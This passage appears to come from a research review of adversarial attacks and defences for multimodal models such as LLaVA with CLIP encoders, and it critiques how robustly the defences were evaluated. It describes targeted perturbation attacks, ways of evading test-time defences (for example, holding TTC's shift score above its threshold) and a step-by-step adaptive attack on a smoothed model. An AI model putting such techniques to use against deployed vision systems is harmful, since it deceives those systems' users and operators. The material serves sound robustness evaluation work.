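Adversarial tuning of a LLaVA with plain CLIP nearly halved its clean caption score. It also lowered the caption score under a single APGD run at 4/255, from 9.6 to 3.3.

The frozen encoder explains a good part of this. Suppose an attacker can perturb a photograph of a dog and one of a bus so that the encoder gives both the same vectors. The language model then receives identical input and can't describe both correctly, however it has been trained. Perturbations within 4/255 move plain CLIP's vectors so far that many pairs of images can probably be made to nearly match. The language model is then trained to give correct answers that the perturbed vectors no longer support. The easiest way to lower the loss is to rely less on the image and guess from the question, which also harms answers about clean images.

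A LLaVA with two encoders side by side shows the same weakness. With AdvXL-G as its only encoder, LLaVA scored 75.6 on COCO under a single APGD run at 8/255. When Malik and colleagues added plain CLIP as a second encoder, the score fell to 10.9, close to the 8.4 of plain CLIP alone. Corrupting plain CLIP was enough to ruin the caption, even with the robust encoder still in place.

Freezing the encoder can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang, Xie and colleagues let the encoder change during adversarial tuning, at one twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the model, and with plain CLIP they still got a "completely crashed model". The failure probably lies in the training signal, since FARE makes CLIP's encoder considerably more robust in just two epochs. FARE gives the encoder a stable target vector for every image, whereas in adversarial instruction tuning the encoder learns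 only through a language model whose output is also disrupted by the perturbed images.

Both papers conclude that a robust encoder is a prerequisite, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that plain CLIP is too fragile a starting point for these particular recipes. Neither paper reports adversarial instruction tuning from a FARE encoder, which would show how much robustness is enough. They also don't report starting with a tiny perturbation budget and raising it gradually, a natural remedy when attacks overwhelm a model early in training.

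### Should the encoder keep learning?

Once the encoder is robust, letting it continue to learn can undo some of that robustness. Malik and colleagues compared adversarial tuning of AdvXLCLIP-L with the encoder frozen and with the encoder updated:

| Captioning under attack | Encoder frozen | Encoder updated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, 4/255 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 1.8 |
| APGD, 8/255 | 65.3 | 59.3 | 6.0 |
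| APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 | 43.5 | 35.1 | 8.4 |

The harm is small under the attack most like the one used in training and grows as the attack gets stronger. This suggests that the encoder adapts to short PGD runs at 4/255 and loses some of the broader robustness it learned in pretraining. With the encoder updated, the caption score under the ensemble is below the 41.6 from ordinary tuning. Question answering suffers less, and its 28.3% is still above the 25.9% from ordinary tuning.

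Malik and colleagues take this to mean that the encoder's pretrained features need protecting. That is plausible, since instruction tuning uses far fewer and less varied images than pretraining. But Wang, Xie and colleagues updated their encoder and still improved on ordinary tuning. Their low learning rate may have prevented damage to the pretrained features. They didn't publish a version with the encoder frozen, which might have done even better.

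### What accounts for the gain

AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE both use the ViT-L/14 architecture, so model size does not explain AdvXLCLIP-L's lead. But the two encoders differ in several ways, and only some of these differences can be ruled out as the cause.

Retraining LLaVA is another. In the main comparison, FARE goes into an existing LLaVA, while the AdvXL encoders get a LLaVA trained around them. Malik and colleagues also retrained LLaVA around FARE in a separate experiment, with full fine-tuning of the language model. FARE's clean captioning improved from 87.6 to 92.7, but its average under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 barely moved, from 13.0 to 13.6. AdvXL-G scored 35.1 in the same experiment. On questions, FARE scored 13.2% and AdvXL-G 22.1%. Fitting LLaVA to the encoder evidently helps with clean images and does almost nothing for FARE's robustness. (The Sim-CLIP scores in that experiment repeat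 the plug-in ones, so it gives no such check for Sim-CLIP.)

The remaining possible explanations are the amount of adversarial training, the kind of data, and FARE's requirement to stay close to CLIP. Malik and colleagues single out the data, calling multimodal pretraining the critical factor and arguing that large-scale training without text is insufficient. Their evidence that it is insufficient comes from the small ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet, which can't show what large-scale adversarial training on images without captions would achieve.

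The AdvXL experiments separate these factors a little better, though only for ImageNet classification. All four models in the table use the same ViT-L/16 architecture and finish with adversarial training on full-size images.

| Pretraining data | Images seen in pretraining | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 256 million | 55.0% |
| With ImageNet-21K added (13 million labelled images) | 256 million | 56.1% |
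| With ImageNet-21K added | 789 million | 58.3% |
| With LAION-400M added (400 million captioned images) | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |

More varied images helped even without longer training, and longer training helped further. The last step adds captions and new images and also more than triples the amount of training, so we can't tell how much the captions contributed. For comparison, FARE processes about 2.6 million images in its two epochs, a thousandth of the number in the last row.

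Web captions may improve robustness even in fine-tuning. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) starts from ordinary CLIP, as TeCoA and FARE do, but matches perturbed images with their web captions instead of class labels, and reports better zero-shot robustness than the standard method. If that gain carries over to LLaVA, some of AdvXLCLIP-L's lead comes from its data and wouldn't require adversarial training from scratch.

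The result may also be hard to reproduce. The official code release, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), includes two encoders, both trained with the final ImageNet stage. Neither is AdvXLCLIP-L, and the original AdvXL paper reports no results for ViT-L/14. Malik and colleagues say all their encoders are publicly available, but other researchers would need to know how many images AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on, and at what budget, to design a matched comparison.

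### How close the attacks come to the worst case

The defences in this section consist entirely of the model's weights, with no detector, added noise or image correction. The attacker and the deployed model compute the same differentiable function, so a white-box gradient attack through the whole model is already close to adaptive. The attacker doesn't need to approximate a missing derivative or average over random draws.

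The attacker still has to choose an objective, a number of steps and a numerical precision, and the search can get stuck. Adversarial training can itself mask gradients, as it did for thermometer encoding. APGD-Ensemble partly covers the choice of objective and precision. Malik and colleagues tried two variants of the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient method, on the adversarially tuned AdvXLCLIP-L at 8/255 and found robustness consistent with the APGD results. This makes a flaw specific to APGD less likely, though a loss landscape that causes one gradient method to fail may cause others to fail too.

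Transferred attacks provide a partly independent check on direct attacks. If images made to fool another model did more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack would be faulty. A direct attack on AdvXL-G cut its COCO score to 46.6, while images made against the related model AdvXL-H left the score at 95.1 and images made against FARE at 8/255 left it at 104.6. In a separate test at 16/255, with perturbations made on five other vision models, AdvXLCLIP-L identified the main object 10 to 12 points more often than the closest hardened baselines. That test used only 100 images, and passing such checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound.

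The longest targeted attacks ran for 10,000 APGD steps. At 8/255, most of them succeeded against FARE, but the models with AdvXLCLIP-L largely resisted them. Wang, Xie and colleagues used 5,000 steps, six texts and ten images per text. Only one of their 60 attacks on FARE succeeded at 8/255, so a low success rate in their test is weak evidence of robustness by itself. The two studies also used different texts and FARE encoders of different resolution, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference.

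Their results at 16/255 are more informative because the attack was strong enough to succeed against FARE in 65% of attempts. It succeeded in only two of 60 attempts (3.3%) against ΔCLIP with adversarial tuning at 8/255. The perturbed images for the adversarially tuned models also seemed to contain visible fragments of the target text. The attack apparently had to put visible text in the image to make these models write the target sentence, as one would expect if they had stopped responding to patterns that people can't see.

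Most of the comparison relies on untargeted scores, which come from attacks run for 100 steps. Malik and colleagues don't report longer untargeted runs or many random restarts, either of which could lower every score. The large gap between AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE would probably remain, since it has already widened once under a better attack. The gains of 1.9 and 4.3 points from adversarial instruction tuning are less certain. Both versions of the model use the same frozen encoder, so an attack on the encoder alone would produce the same corrupted vectors for both. If the adversarially tuned version still gave better answers, its language model would have learned to handle corrupted input in general. Otherwise, the tuning would mainly have taught it to resist attacks that follow its own gradients.

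## Feature smoothing compared with adversarially trained encoders

FARE, TeCoA and the AdvXL encoders get their robustness from training on perturbed images. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models*, leave CLIP's weights unchanged and average its output vectors over noisy copies of each image. They prove a limit on how far an attacker can turn the averaged vector, then put the smoothed encoder into LLaVA and test it against the same attacks as FARE and TeCoA. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches so far. Smoothed CLIP does much better, but the perturbations are many times larger than the proof covers, so the result depends on how strong the attacks were.

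### A limit on the angle

Write h for the encoder, with its output scaled to length one, and η for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The smoothed encoder returns the average vector

$$\hat h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[h(x+\eta)\right]$$

How much this average can move under attack depends on how steady the original encoder is under noise. Xia and colleagues measure this with a Gaussian robustness score:

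$$S(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\cos(h(x+\eta),\,h(x))\big]\Big)$$

The score is 1 if noise never changes the vector's direction, and 0.5 if the cosine between the noisy and clean vectors averages zero. Their main theorem says that for any perturbation δ

$$\cos\big(\hat h(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

whenever the right-hand side is positive.

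Suppose that at σ = 0.5 the noisy vectors have an average cosine of 0.9 with the clean one. The score is then 0.95, and Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. A perturbation of length 0.25 subtracts 0.5 from this, leaving 1.145, and Φ(1.145) is 0.874. The smoothed vector's cosine with the clean vector is therefore at least 0.75. For a perturbation of length 0.5, the guarantee drops to 0.48.

The proof has three steps.

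1. Take the clean vector h(x) as a fixed reference and give each noisy copy the score (1 + cosine)/2, which lies between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Salman and colleagues' limit on how fast a score averaged over Gaussian noise can change, which bounds how far δ can lower the average.
3. Convert the average score back into the dot product of the averaged vector and the reference. The averaged vector has length one or less, so scaling it up to length one can only raise a positive dot product.

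The paper's lemma, read literally, lets the reference vector change with the image. That version is false because the unsmoothed encoder's output can change abruptly between two nearby images. The theorem needs only the version with a fixed reference vector, which the proof establishes.

The second step allows for the worst-case encoder, which returns h(x) everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and −h(x) on the other. CLIP does not behave this way, so the bound is probably quite pessimistic.

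Xia and colleagues' contribution is to choose a score that suits an image encoder and to make CLIP steady enough under noise for the bound to be useful. They overstated the novelty in their January 2026 version by describing ordinary smoothing as inherently restricted to classification. The result of Salman and colleagues covers any averaged score between 0 and 1, and Kumar and Goldstein had already certified networks with more complex outputs in 2021.

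Xia and colleagues count a vector as safe while its cosine with the clean vector is at least 0.5, an angle of up to 60 degrees. Setting the bound equal to 0.5 gives the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(0.75)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674. In the example above, R is 0.485. An image whose score is 0.75 or lower gets no certificate at all.

### The denoiser and the feature mapper

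CLIP's vectors shift a good deal under noise, so its scores are low. Fine-tuning CLIP on noisy images would raise them, but might require retraining the language model that uses its vectors. Xia and colleagues instead keep the whole multimodal model frozen and add two small networks, one before the encoder and one after it.

The first is a denoiser D, a network of about 10 megabytes that receives the noisy image and the noise level. It learns to restore the clean image and, at the same time, to restore the vector that CLIP gives the clean image:

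$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\cos\big(h(D(x+\eta)),\,h(x)\big) + \lambda\,\|x-D(x+\eta)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The published formula lacks the minus sign, evidently by mistake. The feature term matters because a picture can look clean to a person and still produce the wrong vector.

The second network, the feature mapper, corrects the remaining error in the encoder's output. It has three blocks that combine attention, convolution and ordinary layers, and it adds a correction to the vectors instead of replacing them. Its training loss has three terms. The first penalizes distance from the clean vectors. The second keeps the mean and spread of each feature near their usual values, since the language model was trained on vectors with those statistics. The third pushes the correction towards zero when there is no noise.

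The theorem still holds with both networks in place. Denoising, encoding and correcting together form a single function of the noisy image, and the proof works for any function whose output has length one. In the January version, CLIP alone had an average certified radius of 0.41 at σ = 0.5 on images from ten ImageNet classes. Adding only the denoiser raised this to 0.46, adding only the mapper raised it to 0.51, and adding both raised it to 0.69.

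### Certified radii for CLIP

The revised version of the paper reports the share of images with a certified similarity above 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the figures for CLIP are:

| ℓ2 radius | Images with certified similarity above 0.5 | ℓ∞ change covered at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94.3% | 0.16/255 |
| 0.5 | 37.2% | 0.33/255 |
| 0.625 | 9.2% | 0.41/255 |
| 0.75 | 0.8% | 0.49/255 |

Nearly every image has some protection, but almost none is protected beyond a radius of 0.75. These shares imply an average radius below 0.6, so they are also hard to reconcile with the January average of 0.69.

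Even these radii are slightly too large, and they are estimates rather than certificates in the strict sense, because Xia and colleagues estimate the score from a finite sample of noisy copies and state no confidence bound for it. The January version used 10,000 copies. For an estimated score of 0.95, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, would then guarantee a true score of at least 0.931 at the usual error probability of 0.001. This would lower the radius from 0.485 to 0.41. A sharper inequality would reduce it less, since the cosine probably varies little from copy to copy.

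For zero-shot classification or retrieval, the averaged vector has to stay closer to the right sentence than to any other. Let a_y be the cosine between the clean image vector and the right sentence, a_k the cosine with a rival sentence, and ρ_k the cosine between the two sentences. The nearest direction that is equally close to both sentences has a cosine with the image vector of

$$\gamma_k = \sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho_k)}}$$

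With γ* for the largest of these values over all rivals, the certified radius for the top-ranked sentence is

$$R_{\text{top}} = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\gamma^*}{2}\right)\right)$$

This condition is hard to meet when the captions are similar. Suppose the correct caption scores 0.02 higher than the next best caption, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Then γ* is 0.9995, and the image needs a robustness score above 0.99975 to get any retrieval radius. An image with a score of 0.95 gets no retrieval radius, although its similarity radius is 0.485. Certified retrieval on COCO, where many captions describe similar scenes, is therefore far weaker than the certified similarity in the table.

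Classification on a subset of ImageNet looks much better, with a certified accuracy of 50.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and σ = 0.5. This seems to conflict with the table, in which almost no image reaches 0.75. Since γ* can't be negative, R_top can exceed the similarity radius of the same vector by at most 0.674σ, or 0.34. An R_top of 1.0 would therefore require a similarity radius of at least 0.66, but only 9.2% of images reach even 0.625.

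The likely explanation is that the classification certificate applies to a different vector. The paper's general theorem for predictions compares "normalized" clean and adversarial predictions, which suggests that Xia and colleagues smooth the output of a trained classification head. A head trained to separate a few classes can give a steady output even when the underlying CLIP vector changes. The certificate is valid for the classifier, but LLaVA has no such head, so the 50.0% does not carry over to it.

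The January version also compared feature smoothing with the ordinary smoothing procedure of Cohen and colleagues on ten ImageNet classes, using the same encoder, denoiser and mapper. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was nearly equal, at 84.0% for feature smoothing and 84.4% for ordinary smoothing. Feature smoothing led by 83.0% to 77.0% at a radius of 0.5, and by 69.2% to 67.0% at a radius of 1.0. However, the two methods used different types of classification head, and ordinary smoothing normally includes a confidence bound that lowers its certified accuracy, which feature smoothing omits. Either difference could explain the 2.2-point lead at a radius of 1.0.

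### From similar features to the right answer

The theorem covers only the encoder, but a certificate for LLaVA would have to cover the text it generates. Xia and colleagues say that certifying the whole model would be too resource-intensive and difficult. Jain and colleagues likewise describe certification as well suited to single perception components but not yet achievable for text generation and instruction-following.

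An attack can still change a model's answer when the image features stay similar on average. LLaVA represents an image as a grid of 576 vectors. If three quarters of them stayed exactly the same and the other 144 flipped to their opposites, the average cosine similarity would be 0.5. Those 144 vectors could easily include everything the model needs to answer a question about a road sign.

Xia and colleagues' measurements also show that similarity is a poor guide to accuracy. In their classification test on LLaVA, TeCoA's vectors under the FOA attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.626 with their clean versions, slightly above smoothed CLIP's 0.600. But LLaVA classified only 29.0% of the images correctly with TeCoA, compared with 87.2% with smoothed CLIP. With FARE, the average similarity was 0.521, above the certificate's threshold, but LLaVA's accuracy was 24.8%.

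They attribute this to adversarial training, which shifts the distribution of an encoder's vectors and, in their view, causes problems on unfamiliar data. This can't be the main reason for FARE's result, because without an attack FARE classified 93.4% of the same kind of images correctly, one point more than plain CLIP. A simpler explanation is that direction matters as well as distance. A short move towards another class's vectors does more harm than a long move that isn't towards any other class, and a single cosine can't be used to distinguish them.

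### The results on LLaVA

The comparison uses LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its smoothed encoder averages only eight noisy copies, at σ = 0.25, which adds about 0.28 seconds per image. The tests use 100 images to caption, 500 images from ten ImageNet classes, and 100 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions with pictures. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 16/255.

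All three attacks perturb an image to bring its features closer to those of a chosen target image. AttackVLM, from 2023, is the oldest. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches local regions of the image to the target across several encoders at once, and reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. FOA, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), builds on M-Attack by aligning the features more closely. It had a higher success rate than M-Attack on all six open models and all five closed ones in that paper's main tests.

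The figures below are for FOA. "Smoothed" means noise averaging with the denoiser and the mapper, both trained on plain CLIP and reused unchanged for FARE and TeCoA.

| Vision encoder | Captions correct | Target caption produced | Classes correct | Target class produced | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 1% | 94% | 3.8% | 81.0% | 22% |
| FARE | 19% | 51% | 24.8% | 39.8% | 32% |
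| TeCoA | 21% | 37% | 29.0% | 20.0% | 31% |
| Smoothed CLIP | 65% | 6% | 87.2% | 0.2% | 43% |
| Smoothed FARE | 43% | 14% | 66.2% | 1.0% | 38% |
| Smoothed TeCoA | 39% | 10% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 34% |

Smoothed CLIP leads on all three tasks. It also leads on all three with OpenFlamingo, another multimodal language model, where it got 57% of captions right under FOA, compared with 20% for FARE and 21% for TeCoA. These gaps are too large to be chance, even with 100 images.

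The scoring method for captions somewhat favours smoothed CLIP. A caption counted as correct if a language-model judge rated it similar enough to undefended LLaVA's caption for the clean image. This favours a defence that keeps CLIP's weights and trains its additions to reproduce CLIP's vectors. But the classification test doesn't have this bias, and smoothed CLIP's lead is larger there.

The results on the question set are less informative. Plain CLIP still scored 22% under attack, probably because a model can often work out the answer from the text alone. Under M-Attack, FARE and smoothed CLIP both scored 47%. The clean scores also look unreliable because they come from only 100 questions. Xia and colleagues found that TeCoA lowered LLaVA's accuracy on clean images from 54% to 38%, while Schlarmann and colleagues, who used about 10,000 ScienceQA questions, measured a drop from 64.5% to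 59.9%. Smoothing kept clean accuracy at 54%, which is encouraging but rests on the same small sample.

### Perturbations beyond every certificate

At 224×224 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 permits an ℓ2 change of up to 24.3, more than thirty times the largest radius in the certificate table, which 0.8% of images reached. In the January version, CLIP with both added networks had an average radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.25, the noise level used on LLaVA. At that noise level, a perturbation of length 24.3 shifts the distribution of noisy copies by 97 standard deviations. The original and perturbed distributions then barely overlap, so the theorem places no limit on the encoder's output.

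The 87.2% therefore has no more proof behind it than FARE's 24.8%.

The attack budget of 16/255 also puts FARE and TeCoA at a disadvantage. Xia and colleagues used the official encoders unchanged, and Schlarmann and colleagues had trained these at 2/255 and 4/255, so the attacker had at least four times the budget that the encoders were trained to withstand. FARE had already lost most of its caption score at 8/255 under APGD-Ensemble, so its collapse at 16/255 is unsurprising. Encoders with more adversarial training, such as ΔCLIP, are far more robust at this budget, but the comparison with smoothing did not include ΔCLIP or AdvXLCLIP-L.

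Doubling the budget again changes the order. These are the classification results under FOA at both budgets:

| Vision encoder | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| FARE | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| TeCoA | 29.0% | 12.0% |
| Smoothed CLIP | 87.2% | 35.2% |
| Smoothed FARE | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| Smoothed TeCoA | 58.8% | 32.0% |

Smoothed CLIP loses 52 points and smoothed FARE only 18, so smoothing FARE gives the best result at 32/255. Noise is probably smoothed FARE's main disadvantage at 16/255. Gaussian noise alone cut unsmoothed FARE's accuracy from 93.4% to 72.8%, but plain CLIP's only from 92.4% to 80.4%. FARE also used a mapper fitted to another encoder. Under the stronger attack, FARE's adversarial training more than offset both disadvantages.

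A better search at 16/255 might have a similar effect to a larger budget, because both let the attacker find more harmful perturbations. If so, smoothed FARE could overtake smoothed CLIP at 16/255 too. The result fits Salman and colleagues' finding that, for classifiers, adversarial training and smoothing worked better together if the training included the noise. Nobody has yet trained a CLIP encoder that way and used it in LLaVA.

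### Did the attacks account for the noise?

Xia and colleagues call their tests white-box because the attacker has full access to the encoder, the denoiser and the mapper. But access alone doesn't make an attack adaptive, and they ran all three attacks in their original configurations. M-Attack and FOA use random crops and groups of encoders because they were designed to transfer to commercial models whose weights the attacker can't see. An attacker who has the weights needs neither, but must deal with the fresh noise the model adds on every run.

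An attack that averages its gradients over the noise would address that. The paper describes the attack settings and the threat model but doesn't say that its attacks did this. Averaging could make a large difference, as it did when Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers.

Several of Xia and colleagues' own results suggest that the noise got in the attackers' way. The clearest is the ablation on LLaVA under FOA:

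| Defence | Classes correct | Target class produced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Noise averaging alone | 70.4% | 0.6% |
| Noise averaging and denoiser | 76.2% | 0.8% |
| Noise averaging and mapper | 74.2% | 0.2% |
| All three | 87.2% | 0.2% |

Averaging over eight noisy copies, with no trained component, raises accuracy under attack from 3.8% to 70.4%. Without an attack, plain CLIP gets 80.4% of noisy images right. The attack therefore lowers accuracy by roughly ten points when the model adds noise, compared with almost 89 points for undefended LLaVA. Random noise may remove much of the adversarial pattern, but the same result would appear if the attacker had optimized the pattern for a model without noise. Athalye and colleagues broke earlier randomized defences that had looked strong because the attacks used to test them did not account for the randomness.

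The number of noisy copies also has little effect on accuracy. In a separate test under FOA, LLaVA with a lightweight denoiser classified 84.4% of images correctly with one noisy copy, 87.8% with eight and 86.8% with sixteen. A single copy involves no averaging, so the theorem does not apply to it, and most of the measured gain must come from adding and then removing noise. A larger denoiser based on a diffusion model gave similar results, with 86.2% for one copy and 89.6% for eight.

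Oddly, FOA is much stronger than M-Attack against FARE but no stronger against smoothed CLIP. FARE's caption accuracy is 44% under M-Attack and 19% under FOA, while smoothed CLIP's is 63% under M-Attack and 65% under FOA. Xia and colleagues read this as a sign that smoothing withstands stronger attacks where adversarial training fails. It may equally mean that FOA's improvements over M-Attack don't help against noise, in which case the two attacks amount to a single test of the smoothed model.

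### Did they aim at the answer?

FOA, M-Attack and AttackVLM all work on the encoder's vectors, and none sends gradients through the language model to make a correct answer less likely. They are also targeted, so each has to reproduce the features of one particular image, even though any wrong answer would count against the defence. The 0.2% success rates in the tables show that the attacks seldom reached their target class, but not how often an untargeted attack would have caused some other mistake.

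The revised paper tests smoothed CLIP against APGD at an ℓ2 budget of 16. The attack turned nearly every vector by more than 60 degrees, leaving only 0.6% with a similarity above 0.5, but it rarely changed the class, and classification accuracy remained at 86.2%.

This is strange geometrically. Suppose ten classes have directions at right angles to each other. Even an image vector that points exactly along its own class direction is only 45 degrees from the boundary with any other class, so a turn of more than 60 degrees towards another class would cross it. APGD evidently pushed the vectors away from their clean values without regard to the classes, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions most directions don't point towards any particular class.

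A better-aimed attack might still fail, because the attacker may be able to turn the averaged vector a long way in some directions but only slightly in those that would change the predicted class. APGD already includes a loss based on the difference between two class scores, which would test this directly. Until someone runs APGD with that loss and with gradients averaged over the noise, the 86.2% is better evidence about the attack's objective than about the classifier.

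The test does at least confirm that the certificate describes some real limit, since features that are provably stable under small perturbations do change under large ones. But we can't tell from the theorem which of those changes affect the model's answer.

### What a fair comparison would need

The smoothed LLaVA is fully differentiable, so an adaptive attack on it is expensive but straightforward. At each step, the attacker would:

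1. Draw a batch of noise vectors and add each of them to the perturbed image.
2. Run every noisy copy through the denoiser, the encoder and the mapper, and average the resulting vectors as the deployed model does.
3. Pass the averaged vectors through LLaVA's projection and language model, and compute how likely the correct answer is.
4. Follow the gradient back through all of these parts to the image.

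The attacker should average the vectors before computing the loss, because the deployed model averages them first and writes one answer from the result. Averaging the loss over separate copies would repeat the mistake that weakened early attacks on smoothed classifiers. The deployed model's answers also vary from run to run because it uses only eight copies, so the attacker should repeat this over many groups of eight and lower the average probability of a correct answer. The evaluator would then increase the number of draws until accuracy stopped falling.

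The evaluation should test FARE and TeCoA with an equally strong attack, APGD-Ensemble, at their training budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 and also at 16/255. It should include AdvXLCLIP-L or ΔCLIP as well, so that feature smoothing is compared with the best adversarially trained encoders. Any targeted attacks should run for thousands of steps, as in the earlier tests of FARE.

An ℓ2 test at a budget of 0.25 or 0.5 would make the measurements comparable to the proof's guarantee. For the classifier with a trained head, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack would then show how much uncertainty remains about its robustness. If smoothed CLIP's certified accuracy exceeded FARE's accuracy under attack at the same budget, no future attack could reverse smoothing's advantage there. No other outcome would settle the comparison permanently, but this one may not happen, because FARE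 probably also does well at such small budgets.

Any gain that remains would be easier to explain if Xia and colleagues also trained a denoiser and a mapper for FARE, as they did for plain CLIP. This control would allow a fair comparison between smoothed FARE and smoothed CLIP, and the result at 32/255 suggests that smoothed FARE might perform better.

No independent re-evaluation of feature smoothing seems to have appeared. Xia and colleagues plan to release their code on publication, and until then other groups would have to rebuild the denoiser and mapper. Smoothed CLIP leads TeCoA by 58 points and FARE by 62 in classification at 16/255. Part of that lead may well remain under a noise-averaged attack on the final answer, because the denoiser and the averaging change what the language model receives, but the published tests don't show how much.

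## Noise and image correction at test time without a certificate

Feature smoothing has a certificate, but it achieved its high scores on LLaVA against perturbations that the certificate doesn't cover. Several other defences change the image or the prompt at test time and have no certificate. They need no adversarial training, usually reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly, and often score higher than adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Most of those scores come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the defence.

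### Three attackers

An attacker who has the weights of an adversarially trained encoder has the whole defence. A test-time defence adds a step between the image and the model, so its robustness score depends on how fully the attack accounts for that step.

- An *unaware attacker* has the model's weights and computes the perturbation on the undefended model.
- A *noise-averaging attacker* knows that the defence adds noise and follows the loss averaged over many noise draws.
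- An *end-to-end attacker* differentiates through the whole defence, including any detector, image correction or prompt tuning.

In 2022 Francesco Croce and others evaluated test-time defences for ordinary image classifiers. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, cite that work as showing that attacks designed for such defences can get past them, but they tested their own defence, TTC, only against attackers who were unaware of it.

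### Counterattacking the image

TTC (test-time counterattack) relies on how CLIP's vector for an image moves when someone adds random noise n to the image. With f for the vision encoder, Xing and colleagues measure the relative shift

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Under noise of up to 4/255, attacked images shift less than clean ones. Under stronger noise, their shift grows disproportionately. The paper calls this "false stability" and suggests that PGD moves an image to a point where small random changes hardly affect the encoder's output. TTC uses the effect to decide which images to correct:

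1. Add uniform noise of up to 4/255 to the incoming image and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. Otherwise, run a few PGD steps that push the encoder's output as far as possible from its value for the incoming image, within a budget of 4/255.
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, with more weight on the later ones, add the result to the image and classify it.

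The counterattack needs no label. It moves the vector away from where the attacker put it, and it works if the vector ends up closer to the correct class than to any other.

Averaged over 16 classification datasets, TTC raised CLIP's accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%. Clean accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 59.8%. TeCoA and FARE encoders that Xing and colleagues fine-tuned themselves scored 26.5% and 20.0% under the same attack. At 4/255, TTC scored 20.6% with five counterattack steps instead of two, compared with 10.0% for TeCoA and 3.7% for FARE. The extra steps substantially reduced clean accuracy on some datasets, including from 59.7% to 34.0% on ImageNet.

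This comparison favours TTC in two ways. First, the attack on TeCoA and FARE was end-to-end, since their weights are the whole defence, while the attack on TTC ignored the counterattack. Second, the fine-tuned encoders were unusually weak because Xing and colleagues trained them on a smaller dataset, TinyImageNet, with only two PGD steps. At 4/255, their FARE encoder classified 0.65% of ImageNet images correctly and TTC classified 12.7%, whereas the original FARE got about 35% under a stronger attack. The original FARE started from a better version of CLIP, which explains part of the gap between the two FARE encoders.

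In an appendix, Xing and colleagues write out an attack designed for TTC. It replaces the image in the classification loss with an approximation of the corrected image,

$$\varphi(x) \approx x + \delta^0 + \eta\,\nabla_\delta \|f(x+\delta^0)-f(x)\|$$

where δ⁰ is the random starting noise and η the step size of the counterattack. PGD then looks for an image that the model still misclassifies after correction. The attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which takes more memory but is otherwise routine. The paper gives no scores for this attack.

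An attacker may be able to defeat TTC more easily by adding a term to the loss that keeps τ at or above the 0.2 threshold. TTC would then add only random noise to the image instead of starting its counterattack, and random noise alone left CLIP with 3.9% accuracy at 1/255 and 0.06% at 4/255.

Even an attacker unaware of the defense can do much better than ten-step PGD. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran TTC on CLIP ViT-B/16 at 4/255. Weighting their results by the number of datasets in each group gives an average robust accuracy of 8.5% under PGD and 0.3% under 50 steps of AutoAttack's targeted APGD. They report the same clean accuracy for TTC at both budgets, so they probably didn't increase the number of counterattack steps for the larger one. That may explain why their PGD score is below 20.6%, but the fall from 8.5% to 0.3% comes from the stronger attack.

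### Tuning the prompt over several views

R-TPT, which Sheng and colleagues published in 2025, adjusts CLIP's text prompt separately for every incoming image:

1. Make several altered views of the image, for example by cropping it.
2. Tune the prompt so that CLIP becomes more confident about each view on its own.
3. Combine the predictions for all the views, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

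Entropy measures confidence here. If p_v,k is the probability that CLIP gives to class k for view v, the second step lowers

$$\sum_v H(p_v), \qquad H(p_v) = -\sum_k p_{v,k}\log p_{v,k}$$

An alternative is to lower the entropy of the average prediction, but this also pushes the predictions for different views to agree, which is risky when the model still assigns some views to the attacker's class.

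Cropping and rescaling can weaken a perturbation because the attacker optimized it for pixels in their original positions. But an attacker who expects these transformations can average over them when optimizing. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a defence based on random resizing to zero this way.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, R-TPT averaged 51.2% under PGD at 1/255 and 63.3% on clean images, almost the same as plain CLIP's 63.6%. At 4/255 it averaged 35.4% under PGD and 30.5% under targeted APGD, so it withstood this stronger attack far better than TTC did. These standard attacks did not go through the prompt tuning. R-TPT is also slow, taking 176 milliseconds per image compared with 3.4 for plain CLIP.

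### Detecting an attack, then correcting it

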